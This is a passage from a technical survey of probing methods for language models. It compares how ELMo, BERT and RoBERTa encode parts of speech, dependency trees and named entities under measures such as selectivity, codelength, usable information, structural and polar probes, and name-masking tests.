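Layer 1 is better for parts of speech by codelength, but layer 2 is better by selectivity. The two methods disagree because selectivity subtracts a control score, while the codelength for real tags does not correct for what the probe gains by recognising words. Subtracting the codelength for real tags from the codelength for control tags gives 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, so layer 2 is also ahead when the comparison with control tags is made in bits.

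### Random networks

Voita and Titov also applied online coding to seven edge-probing tasks, comparing ELMo with a randomised version like the one Tenney and colleagues built. Codelengths are again in kilobits, and only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the datasets differ in size.

| Task | Layer 0 | Trained, layer 1 | Trained, layer 2 | Random, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | **192** | 216 | 294 |
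| Constituents | 1,149 | **570** | 680 | 1,081 |
| Dependencies | 175 | **74** | 82 | 106 |
| Named entities | 40 | 27 | **26** | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | **212** | 245 | 365 |
| Coreference | 60 | **51** | 55 | 65 |
| Relations | 15.9 | 8.8 | **8.6** | 11.8 |

At layer 1, part-of-speech accuracy is only 2.1 points higher for the trained network than for the random one (97.8% against 95.7%), but the random network's code is 53% longer. On constituents and semantic roles, layer 1 of the random network barely improves on layer 0, and on coreference it does worse.

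The codelengths give little support to the idea that ELMo's upper layer specialises in meaning. Layer 1 has the shorter code for semantic roles and coreference as well as for syntax. Layer 2 has a slightly shorter code only for named entities and relations. Voita and Titov's other method, variational coding, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and it gives layer 1 the shorter code on all seven tasks.

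### Whether a layer can contain more than the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues question the attempt to separate the layer's contribution from the probe's. They define what a layer holds as the mutual information between its vectors *R* and the labels *T*:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

The mutual information between a label and a layer's vector is H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*), where H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, in bits, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gives the correct label, cannot fall below H(*T* | *R*), and a better probe comes closer to that limit. A researcher estimating mutual information should therefore use the best probe available, however large. This definition does not distinguish between a probe that learns the task and a layer that encodes it.

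The definition also has an awkward consequence. By the data processing inequality, BERT's vectors cannot hold more information about the labels than the sentence *S* does. Pimentel and colleagues add the assumption that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. In principle, one could then work back from the vectors to the sentence, so the sentence cannot hold more information than the vectors either:

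I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ I(*T*; *S*)

The first and last quantities are the same, so all three are equal. The argument also applies to a single word's vector, because above layer 0 that vector depends on the whole sentence and so would identify it. Layers 1 to 12 would then all hold exactly the same information about parts of speech, and a layer profile would reflect only the probes' imperfections.

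Later work supports the assumption that vectors are unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different inputs to a transformer language model produce different vectors. They found no exception in billions of tests on six models and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions of the proof hold for GPT-2, so the only difficulty for this model is computing the input efficiently.

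Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show that real probes fall short of the ideal ones in the theory. They probed multilingual BERT in 11 languages and compared it with fastText, whose word embeddings ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Probing fastText reduces it to 0.39 bits, and probing BERT reduces it to 0.23. In six of the 11 languages, however, BERT leaves slightly more uncertainty than fastText. That would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. BERT helps more with dependency labels, where it beats fastText in every language, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

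They conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative test of contextual vectors. They accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract without adding any information, and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) offer such a definition in *Conditional probing*. They point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information doesn't account for how hard the document is to decode. They conclude that probes should not estimate mutual information.

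They use instead a quantity called 𝒱-information, or usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. A researcher first chooses a family 𝒱 of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. H𝒱(*T* | *R*) is the lowest average −log₂(*p*) that any probe in the family can reach with the vectors, and H𝒱(*T*) is the lowest without them:

I𝒱(*R* → *T*) = H𝒱(*T*) − H𝒱(*T* | *R*)

If the family of probes contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. With a smaller family, a layer can have more usable information than the layers below it, just as decrypting a document makes its topic readable. This addresses the problem raised by Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, but it makes every layer profile relative to the kind of probe used. Choosing linear probes therefore becomes an explicit hypothesis about how the model encodes the labels.

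### Subtracting what the word embedding already gives

Comparing a layer's score with that of layer 0 can hide what the layer adds. Suppose a probe on layer 0 correctly tags 90 words out of 100, and a higher layer represents only the tags of the other ten. A probe on the higher layer alone might get 30 words right, 60 fewer, which makes the layer look useless, but a probe on both layers would get all 100 right.

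Conditional probing therefore gives layer 0 to both probes:

conditional score = score(layer 0 joined to layer *i*) − score(layer 0 joined to zeros)

Kunz and Kuhlmann's gain measure similarly joins two layers, but it compares each layer with the one directly below.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and measured usable information in bits. When they subtracted layer 0's score in the usual way, ELMo's layer 1 added 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech and layer 2 added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so layer 1's lead over layer 2 fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02. For the finer Penn Treebank tags, the lead fell from 0.04 bits to 0.01. Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was therefore largely right. At least half of layer 1's lead comes from information that layer 0 already has, but layer 1 keeps a small lead without it.

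The change is clearer in the 12-layer RoBERTa-base. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about coarse parts of speech remain after probing, so lower values are better.

| RoBERTa-base | Layer alone | Joined to layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.336 | 0.335 |
| Layer 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Layer 4 | **0.117** | 0.109 |
| Layer 8 | 0.129 | **0.108** |
| Layer 11 | 0.154 | 0.111 |
| Layer 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 |

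When the probe reads each layer alone, the layers seem to lose part-of-speech information steadily above layer 4. Almost all of that loss disappears when the probe also has layer 0. The upper layers make the word itself harder to recover, but they keep what context reveals about its part of speech. The best layer moves from 4 to 8, but layer 8's advantage over layer 4 is only 0.001 bits, so this contextual information is better described as level from layer 3 to layer 11.

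Conditioning has less effect on the other tasks. For dependency labels, layer 4 is best with or without conditioning, but the differences between layers are smaller with it. The profiles for named entities and sentiment hardly change.

### Test items that a probe can memorise

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked for memorisation by examining the test data instead of the probe. Across 17 datasets for ten tasks, they counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, a probe can label it in the test without using context. By their count, such items make up 97% of the Penn Treebank tagging test, 71% of the named entities in OntoNotes and 45% of its constituents, but only 3% of the relations.

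The 97% figure for tagging looks too high as a measure of how much of the task memorising can solve, because a probe on ELMo's layer 0 can learn each word's usual tag and still reaches only about 94%. The 97% may be closer to the share of test words that occur anywhere in the training data.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items and tested probes on the top layer of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, and on copies with random weights. The table shows the accuracy of a one-hidden-layer probe on BERT. The figures for the full test sets are calculated from the percentage drops the paper reports.

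| Task and dataset | Full test: trained | Full test: random | Filtered test: trained | Filtered test: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Named entities, OntoNotes | 89.3 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Naming a dependency, Penn Treebank | 93.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Recognising a head, Penn Treebank | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |

Filtering lowers random BERT's performance more than trained BERT's in 11 of the 17 datasets. For tagging, it widens the gap between them from 14 points to 35. For recognising heads, however, the gap shrinks slightly.

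These results show that a random network's high score can come largely from repeated test items. They are weaker evidence about context, because the random copies also have random word embeddings, whereas the random ELMo keeps its trained layer 0. If most of the remaining words in the tagging test are new to the probe, random embeddings give it almost no information about them, while trained embeddings place a new word near similar familiar ones. Part of the wider gap between BERT and its random copies may come from what BERT learned about single words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra probed only the top layer, so their study cannot show whether filtering would change which layer scores best.

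They also argue that codelengths may be unnecessary for large datasets, because a simple probe on filtered data already separates trained from random networks. In a standard approximation, a probe's description length depends only on its number of weights and the number of examples, which are the same for both networks. But different tasks can need probes of different sizes. When Voita and Titov let training remove unneeded units, the two hidden layers of their probe on ELMo's layer 1 shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags.

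### Predicting the vectors from the labels

A probe can read a label accurately from a small part of the vector, so its score does not show how much of the vector the label accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction with an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts a layer's vectors from known features of the word and sentence. They remove one set of features, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. For example, if the unexplained variance is 0.40 with all the features, 0.44 without syntax and 0.55 without the words, syntax contributes 0.04 and the words 0.15 beyond the other features.

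The syntactic features include a word's part of speech, its dependency label and its depth in the parse tree. FastText embeddings represent the words. In BERT-base, removing the syntactic features from the regression raises the unexplained variance at every layer, even though the regression still has the words. Removing the words raises it more, also at every layer. Shen and colleagues conclude that syntax makes a contribution that knowing the word doesn't account for. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, give similar results.

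The ranking of words above syntax is less certain, because the fastText embeddings have 100 numbers per word, more than the syntactic set. When Shen and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 25 numbers in a test on a speech model, the contribution of words fell to about 57% of its original value. The syntactic set also includes the word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT adds position to its vectors at layer 0, so some of the contribution credited to syntax may come from word position.

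The encoding probe can also give results that differ considerably from those of ordinary probes. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance in those layers' activations. Like ordinary probing, the encoding probe measures association and cannot show what the model uses.

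### The best layer for parts of speech under each measure

The encoding probe does not rank layers for parts of speech, because it removes all the syntactic features together, but the other measures do. In ELMo, layer 2 ranks highest only on selectivity. In RoBERTa-base, the best layer shifts from 4 to 8 depending on the measure, though the middle layers differ very little.

| Model | Measure | Best layer | Scores |
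|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Accuracy of a linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 1 | 97.2% against 96.6% at layer 2 |
| ELMo | Selectivity of a linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 2 | 31.4 points against 26.0 at layer 1 |
| ELMo | Online codelength (Voita and Titov) | 1 | 96 kilobits against 115 at layer 2 |
| ELMo | Usable information beyond layer 0's score (Hewitt and colleagues) | 1 | 0.20 bits against 0.16 at layer 2 |
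| ELMo | Conditional probing (Hewitt and colleagues) | 1 | 0.22 bits against 0.20 at layer 2 |
| RoBERTa-base | Uncertainty left by one layer (Hewitt and colleagues) | 4 | 0.117 bits against 0.129 at layer 8 |
| RoBERTa-base | Uncertainty left by one layer joined to layer 0 (Hewitt and colleagues) | 8 | 0.108 bits against 0.109 at layer 4 |

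## Dependency trees as distances between word vectors

A probe that labels one pair of words at a time can score well even if a layer has no consistent representation of the sentence's whole dependency tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested for the whole tree by looking for a linear map of a layer's vectors under which the distance between any two words matches the number of links between them in the tree.

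### From a tree to distances and back

In "Mary made a wonderful film", "Mary" and "film" depend on "made", while "a" and "wonderful" depend on "film". "Mary" is therefore one link away from "made", two from "film" and three from "wonderful". The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree except for the direction of its links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

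A layer's vectors also carry information that has nothing to do with syntax, so the raw distances between them need not match the tree. The structural probe learns a matrix *B* that picks out the relevant part of each vector, and then measures squared distance:

*d*(*i*, *j*)² = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the vectors of words *i* and *j*, and ‖*x*‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *x*. For a sentence of *n* words, the training loss is the average gap between this quantity and the true distance in the tree:

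loss = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ | tree distance(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

The same *B* has to work for every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because it worked better in practice, but there is also a geometric reason. In the example, "film" is linked to three words, which are two links apart from one another. With ordinary distances, any two of them would have to lie on opposite sides of "film", which is impossible for all three at once. With squared distances, the three links only have to be at right angles to one another, because two perpendicular steps of length 1 end at a squared distance of 2 by Pythagoras' theorem. PAIR, a research group at Google, calls this arrangement a Pythagorean embedding and suggests it as a simpler alternative to placing trees in hyperbolic, or curved, space.

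The researcher recovers a tree from the distances by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the share of the true links that this tree contains, ignoring their type and direction.

Suppose *B* places "Mary" at (1, 0, 0), "made" at (0, 0, 0), "a" at (0, 1, 0), "wonderful" at (1, 1, 1) and "film" at (0, 1, 1).

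| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary – made | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary – a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mary – wonderful | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mary – film | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| made – a | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| made – wonderful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| made – film | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a – wonderful | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a – film | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| wonderful – film | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 6. The loss counts each pair in both orders, so it is 12/25 = 0.48. Four pairs have a squared distance of 1, and together they connect all five words, so they form the minimum spanning tree. Three of the four links are right, so the UUAS is 75%. The fourth connects "made" to its neighbour "a" instead of to "film". Linking each word to the next would get two of the four right.

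### Scores for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on every layer of ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large, using the Penn Treebank. They also trained a second probe, under which the squared length of a word's vector approximates the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. The table shows the best layers and four baselines. The distance correlation is 1 when the probe ranks the distances within each sentence in the right order. The last column shows how often the depth probe picks the root.

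| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| ELMo, layer 0, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| ELMo, layer 0, passed through a random LSTM | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
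| BERT-large, layer 15 | **82.5%** | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | **0.87** | **90.1%** |

In both sizes of BERT, the score peaks a little past the middle of the network and falls towards the top. The peaks are one or two layers below those that Liu, Gardner and colleagues found when they tested whether one word is the head of another. In BERT-large, layer 15 recovers the most links, while layer 16 ranks the distances best.

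Training raises ELMo's score 17 points above that of the random LSTM. But all the baselines that use vectors start from ELMo's layer 0, so the table does not show how much of BERT's score comes from training and how much from its architecture.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, also took vectors from halfway through each layer. BERT-base peaked at 81.5% inside layer 8, after the layer had mixed in vectors from other positions but before its small neural network had processed the result. None of the study's four newer or larger models did better. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, reached 78.3%.

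They also probed a RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its UUAS was no higher than 9.3% at any layer, so the probe cannot build trees from any trained vectors. But linking neighbouring words scores about 49%, so this model's vectors seem to lack usable word order as well as syntax.

The probe needs only a small part of the vector. Hewitt and Manning limited *B*'s output to fewer dimensions and found that accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024. An exact Pythagorean embedding needs one dimension for each link in the tree, so 64 dimensions are enough for any single sentence of up to 65 words.

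Scores also depend on which grammar the annotators followed. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combined the distance and depth probes to recover directed trees under two annotation schemes. Universal Dependencies makes a preposition depend on its noun, while its variant Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies makes the noun depend on the preposition. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that BERT and ELMo fitted Universal Dependencies better in most languages. Some of a probe's apparent errors may therefore result from the choice of annotation scheme.

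### An ordinary parser on the same vectors

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked whether syntax needs a special kind of probe. They kept the matrix *B* and the distance formula but replaced the loss with one from an established type of parser. The new loss is the total length of the correct tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree. For the squared distances in the example, the correct tree has length 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the minimum spanning tree has length 4, so the loss is 1. The loss is 0 when no tree is shorter than the correct one.

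The structural probe and the parser were both trained on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe scored higher on distance correlation in all nine.

The difference between the two losses explains this reversal. The structural probe's loss penalises errors in every distance, including the three links between "Mary" and "wonderful". The parser's loss only requires linked words to be closer together than unlinked words, whatever the exact distances. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from the trees that each method recovered, the difference in correlation almost vanished, with the parser ahead by an average of 0.0006.

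They recommend UUAS as the better-understood measure and see no reason to design probes differently from parsers. On that view, the structural probe underestimates how much of the tree a simple method can recover. Hewitt and Manning had accepted that other probes would parse more accurately. Their stricter hypothesis was that distances between all pairs of words follow the tree, which a parser's UUAS doesn't test.

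The comparison covers only the last layer, where BERT's structural probe scores are well below their peak. It therefore does not show how large the parser's advantage would be in the middle layers, or whether the parser's scores would peak at the same layer as the probe's.

### Sentences with grammar but no meaning

In ordinary text, a probe can predict many links from meaning, just as a reader who sees only the words "chef", "cooked" and "soup" can work out which is the subject and which the object. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed such clues by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that have the same grammatical form. They called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Function words such as "the" and "of" stayed in place, so the correct trees did not change.

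They trained the structural probe and the parser on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then tested both on the nonsense sentences. The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points. It still beat every baseline, and with BERT it scored 20.4 points higher than a parser given only fixed word embeddings and word positions.

The structural probe kept much less of its advantage on nonsense sentences. The simplest baseline uses only sentence length, predicting the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's distance correlation was 0.078 higher than this baseline's on normal sentences, but only 0.037 higher on nonsense sentences. RoBERTa's lead shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

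The drop shows that both probes normally benefit from word meaning, but it does not show how much syntax BERT represents. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say the probes, which they trained only on normal text, may be at fault. BERT also never saw the invented words in training and probably splits many of them into pieces, and the experiment used only the vector of each word's first piece. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from unfamiliar spelling rather than missing meaning.

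Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also object that undirected trees without labels are too easy a target. A five-word sentence has only 5³ = 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 relation types in their treebank raises the number to just over a billion.

### Adding the type and direction of each link

A tree made only of distances cannot distinguish "Mary praised Disney" from "Disney praised Mary", because the subject and the object are both one link from the verb. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed that the direction from one vector to the other holds the missing information. Their polar probe keeps the structural probe's distances and adds a loss for angles.

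For two linked words, the arrow between them is *s* = *h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ. The angle loss compares the arrows of two links, *s* and *s*′, after applying *B*:

angle loss = average of (cos(*Bs*, *Bs*′) − *t*)²

The target *t* is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles, so training makes the arrows for all subject links point in one direction and those for all object links in another. The full loss is the distance loss plus ten times the angle loss.

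To label a new link, the researcher compares its arrow with the average arrow of each type and picks the type whose average is closest to parallel with it. If the arrow points the same way as the average, the first word is the head; if it points the opposite way, the second word is.

The two parts of the loss can conflict. In "a long, wonderful film", both adjectives depend on "film" through the same type of link. If both arrows have length 1 and point the same way, the adjectives end up at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. No matrix can satisfy both parts of the loss exactly for such sentences.

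The polar probe still recovers much of the full tree. At layer 16 of BERT-large, it assigned the correct head and type to 70.2% of links. It did so for 62.9% in Llama 2 and 60.6% in Mistral 7B, two much larger models that process text from left to right. The probe's accuracy peaked at layer 16 in all three models, which is two thirds of the way up BERT-large but halfway up the other two.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the angles separately by measuring how often two links of the same type are more nearly parallel than two links of different types. The polar probe reached 95%, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 80% for the raw vectors. A polar probe on a model with random weights scored 50%, which is chance. The raw vectors probably do well because words with the same part of speech have similar vectors, and part of speech often indicates a link's type.

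The polar probe's accuracy is not strong evidence that BERT itself represents a link's type as an angle. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the polar probe only matches the performance of DepProbe (described in *Sort by Structure*, 2022), an earlier linear probe that predicts the type from the dependent word's vector alone.

### Nearby words and deep sentences

The mistaken link between "made" and "a" in the invented example is typical of these probes. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, 2025) trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and examined which links the probes missed. In ordinary web text, the probes were less accurate when the two words were further apart and when the head was deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, they were about as accurate as a tree built from the raw vectors.

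Distance and depth often increase together, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences that vary them separately. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthens the link without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

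A single prepositional phrase could also lead the polar probe to produce a wrong tree. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". This problem was less severe in BERT-large than in the left-to-right models. The probe also made more mistakes when the two nouns had the same number, as in "the keys to the cabinets", so it seems to use agreement to infer the tree.

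*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about Hewitt and Manning's work, reports a more favourable result. In four example sentences, BERT-large's vectors for the subject and its verb stay close even as more nouns come between the two words. Both observations can be true, because a verb can be close to both its subject and the wrong noun. The post also reports other errors in the recovered trees, such as linking "the" to a verb.

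In the 2025 study, how predictable a word was from its context had little effect on the probes' performance. Diego-Simón and colleagues took this to suggest that probes should do better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep ones. The Jabberwocky results seem to conflict with this, but that test used invented words, which lack the familiar vectors that even unexpected real words have.

Vigneaux and colleagues broke down the UUAS by dependency relation. The probes did best on fixed expressions such as "up to" and worst on relations between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Three properties of a relation accounted for 74% of the variation in BERT-base's scores: the average distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and how varied the heads are in meaning. Relations with more varied heads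 scored lower, which they interpret as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax.

They also found that higher layers were more likely to recover links between distant words. The mix of link lengths in the treebank therefore affects this layer profile, as Slobodkin and colleagues showed it does for the pipeline order.

### Small phrases and the main clause

Link length may also explain why *Derivational Probing* found that BERT recovers the links inside small phrases at lower layers than those between the main verb and its direct dependents. The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The concert caused a major stir." In that sentence, the link between "The" and "concert" joins neighbouring words, while the link between "caused" and "stir" joins words that are three words apart. BERT may build small phrases first, or it may simply recover short links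 first. The study did not compare links of equal length, so its results do not show which explanation is right.

In GPT-2, unlike in BERT, small phrases and main-clause links have similar expected layers. Both models were tested on the same sentences, so link length alone does not explain BERT's order. But GPT-2's vectors contain no information from words to the right, which may affect short and long links differently.

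*Derivational Probing* also tested whether the timing matters for subject-verb agreement. The researchers generated 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". They masked each word in turn, combined BERT's probabilities for the missing words, and checked whether the grammatical sentence had the higher total. BERT-base got 984 pairs right and BERT-large 983.

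They then compared the expected layers of the main-clause links in successes and failures. When the model failed, these links tended to appear earlier in BERT-base but later in BERT-large. In one BERT-large success, the subject came close to the verb around layer 5, while in one failure it did so only around layer 12. The researchers suggest that the subject and verb are best connected within a certain range of layers, and that connecting them too early or too late causes errors.

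The evidence for this is thin. It comes from 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models show opposite patterns. An explanation in which both early and late timing can do harm would fit either pattern. The failures chosen as examples are also odd. They are "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" for BERT-base and "The senators behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" for BERT-large. Both nouns in each sentence are plural, so linking the verb to the wrong noun would still give the right verb form. BERT therefore probably didn't prefer "avoids" because it confused which noun was the subject.

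### Trees without a trained probe

All these methods learn from correct trees, so some of their accuracy may come from the training data. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by recovering trees from BERT without further training. It masks one word, such as "film", and records BERT's vector at that position. Then it masks a second word as well, such as "wonderful", and measures how far the vector for "film" moves. A large change means BERT was using "wonderful" to predict "film". Repeating this for every pair gives a table of how strongly each word influences every other word, and a standard algorithm turns the table into a tree.

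The resulting trees matched the annotated ones better than baselines without linguistic information, such as a chain of neighbouring words. This supports the view that the trees do not come only from a probe's training data. The scores are not directly comparable with Hewitt and Manning's, partly because one of the two test sets contained only sentences of up to ten words, which have fewer long links.

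Unlike the structural probe, this method measures how much one word affects BERT's vector for another. Two words can affect each other strongly because of their meaning, even when the tree does not link them. A mismatch with the annotated tree therefore shows only that the strongest influences between words in BERT do not always follow the grammar, and BERT may still hold the syntactic information.

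## Named entities: the name and its context

A dependency always links two words, but a probe can often predict the type of a name from the name alone. "Paris" is a place in most sentences, so a probe can label it correctly at layer 0. This fails for "toronto" in the sentence about the playoffs, where only the other words show that it is a team. A layer profile for named entities averages over both kinds of name, and a probe can score well while making little use of the sentence.

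Finding where a name starts and ends is a separate problem from choosing its type. A probe might label "England" in "Bank of England" as a place and miss that the three words together name an organisation.

### Linear probes on ELMo and BERT

The linear probes of Liu and colleagues had to solve both problems at once on CoNLL 2003, a set of Reuters news stories labelled for people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names. The last column of the table gives the best layer for finding short phrases such as noun and verb groups.

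| Vectors | Best F1 for names | Best layer for names | Best layer for short phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 53.22 | | |
| OpenAI transformer (12 layers) | 58.14 | 12 | 7 |
| ELMo (2 layers) | 82.85 | 1 | 1 |
| ELMo, LSTM variant (4 layers) | 82.06 | 4 | 1 |
| ELMo, transformer variant (6 layers) | 81.21 | 5 | 2 |
| BERT-base (12 layers) | 82.71 | 9 | 7 |
| BERT-large (24 layers) | 84.44 | 17 | 14 |
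| Earlier specialised system | 91.38 | | |

On named entities, ELMo and BERT beat GloVe by about 30 points, compared with less than seven in part-of-speech tagging. The OpenAI transformer gains little over GloVe, partly because its developers trained it on lower-case text, which lacks the capital letters that mark English names. Spelling probably also explains why ELMo's layer 0 scores 64.4 and BERT-base's only 53.5.

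The peaks are broad. Scores for layers 8 to 11 of BERT-base differ by at most 0.3 points, and those for layers 14 to 20 of BERT-large by at most 0.5. ELMo's layer 2 scores only 0.05 points below layer 1. In Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing, ELMo's two layers also added almost the same amount of information about entities, 0.25 bits for layer 1 and 0.24 for layer 2. Most of BERT-base's improvement over layer 0 comes well below its peak, with layer 1 supplying 46% of the total gain and the first four layers 81%.

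All these probes score at least seven points below the specialised system. To find out whether the vectors or the linear probe caused this shortfall, Liu and colleagues tried the same two stronger probes on ELMo that they used for phrases high in the parse tree. The probe with a hidden layer raised the F1 from 82.85 to 87.19, which closes about half the gap, and the probe with its own LSTM did about as well. If the vectors of names lacked context, the LSTM probe should have done clearly better, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the linear probe needed more capacity. A much larger probe, with a two-layer bidirectional LSTM and a hidden layer, reached 90.05.

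This result weakens their broader conclusion that contextual vectors hold little transferable information about entities. But it doesn't show how much of the information comes from context, because the experiment had no control task and the stronger probes may partly have memorised names.

### Masking and swapping names

Researchers can separate the name from its context more directly by hiding one of them. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*. They first fine-tuned BERT-large, training all its weights further on labelled names, so their results describe a trained entity recogniser rather than the layers of a frozen model.

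The word-only test used a copy of BERT fine-tuned on isolated words. The context-only test used the model fine-tuned on full sentences and replaced one word at a time with an unused item from BERT's vocabulary. The table shows F1 for individual words. The Wikipedia column uses the models trained on CoNLL 2003, while MUC-6 is an older news dataset with its own training set.

| Input | CoNLL 2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
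|---|---|---|---|
| Word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| Word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| Context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

Words alone give better results than context alone in all three datasets, but by different margins. About 65% of the name words in the CoNLL test set also occur in its training set, compared with 42% of those in the Wikipedia text. The word-only model scores 22 points lower on Wikipedia than on CoNLL, while the context-only model scores no lower. In MUC-6, context is unusually helpful because 35% of the people's names follow a title such as "Mr."

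The context-only scores are rough estimates. Hiding one word of a longer name leaves the rest visible, so BERT's input still contains "Jakobs" when "Marco" is hidden in "Marco Jakobs". On the other hand, the replacement item did not appear in BERT's fine-tuning data, which may lower its scores.

People often can't identify the entity type from context either. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 cases that a context-only LSTM got wrong and asked annotators to guess the type of the hidden word. The majority chose the right type in only 23.5% of cases and a wrong type in 55.5%, and there was no majority in the remaining 21%. Low scores without the name are therefore partly due to sentences that don't contain enough information to determine the type.

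Swapping names between types is a harsher test, because the name then suggests the wrong label. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) reports that BERT-large, fine-tuned on CoNLL, scored an F1 of only 25.5 when the researchers shuffled the names in the test set, so that a place name could replace a person's name. Training methods designed to reduce reliance on names raised this to 38.6, so the original model had missed some usable context. But the correct label is doubtful in many shuffled sentences. If "Florida" replaces a person's name in a sentence that would suit either a person or a place, "place" is a reasonable answer, but it counts as an error.

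BERT handles new names of the same type much better. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020) replaced names with typical names from other countries, and BERT still found more than 84% of them whatever the country. Models using GloVe lost up to about 10 points of F1. *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (2020), which replaced names with random strings, found that regular name forms are vital for recognising names absent from the training data. It also found that a model learns less from context when the training data covers most of the names it is tested on.

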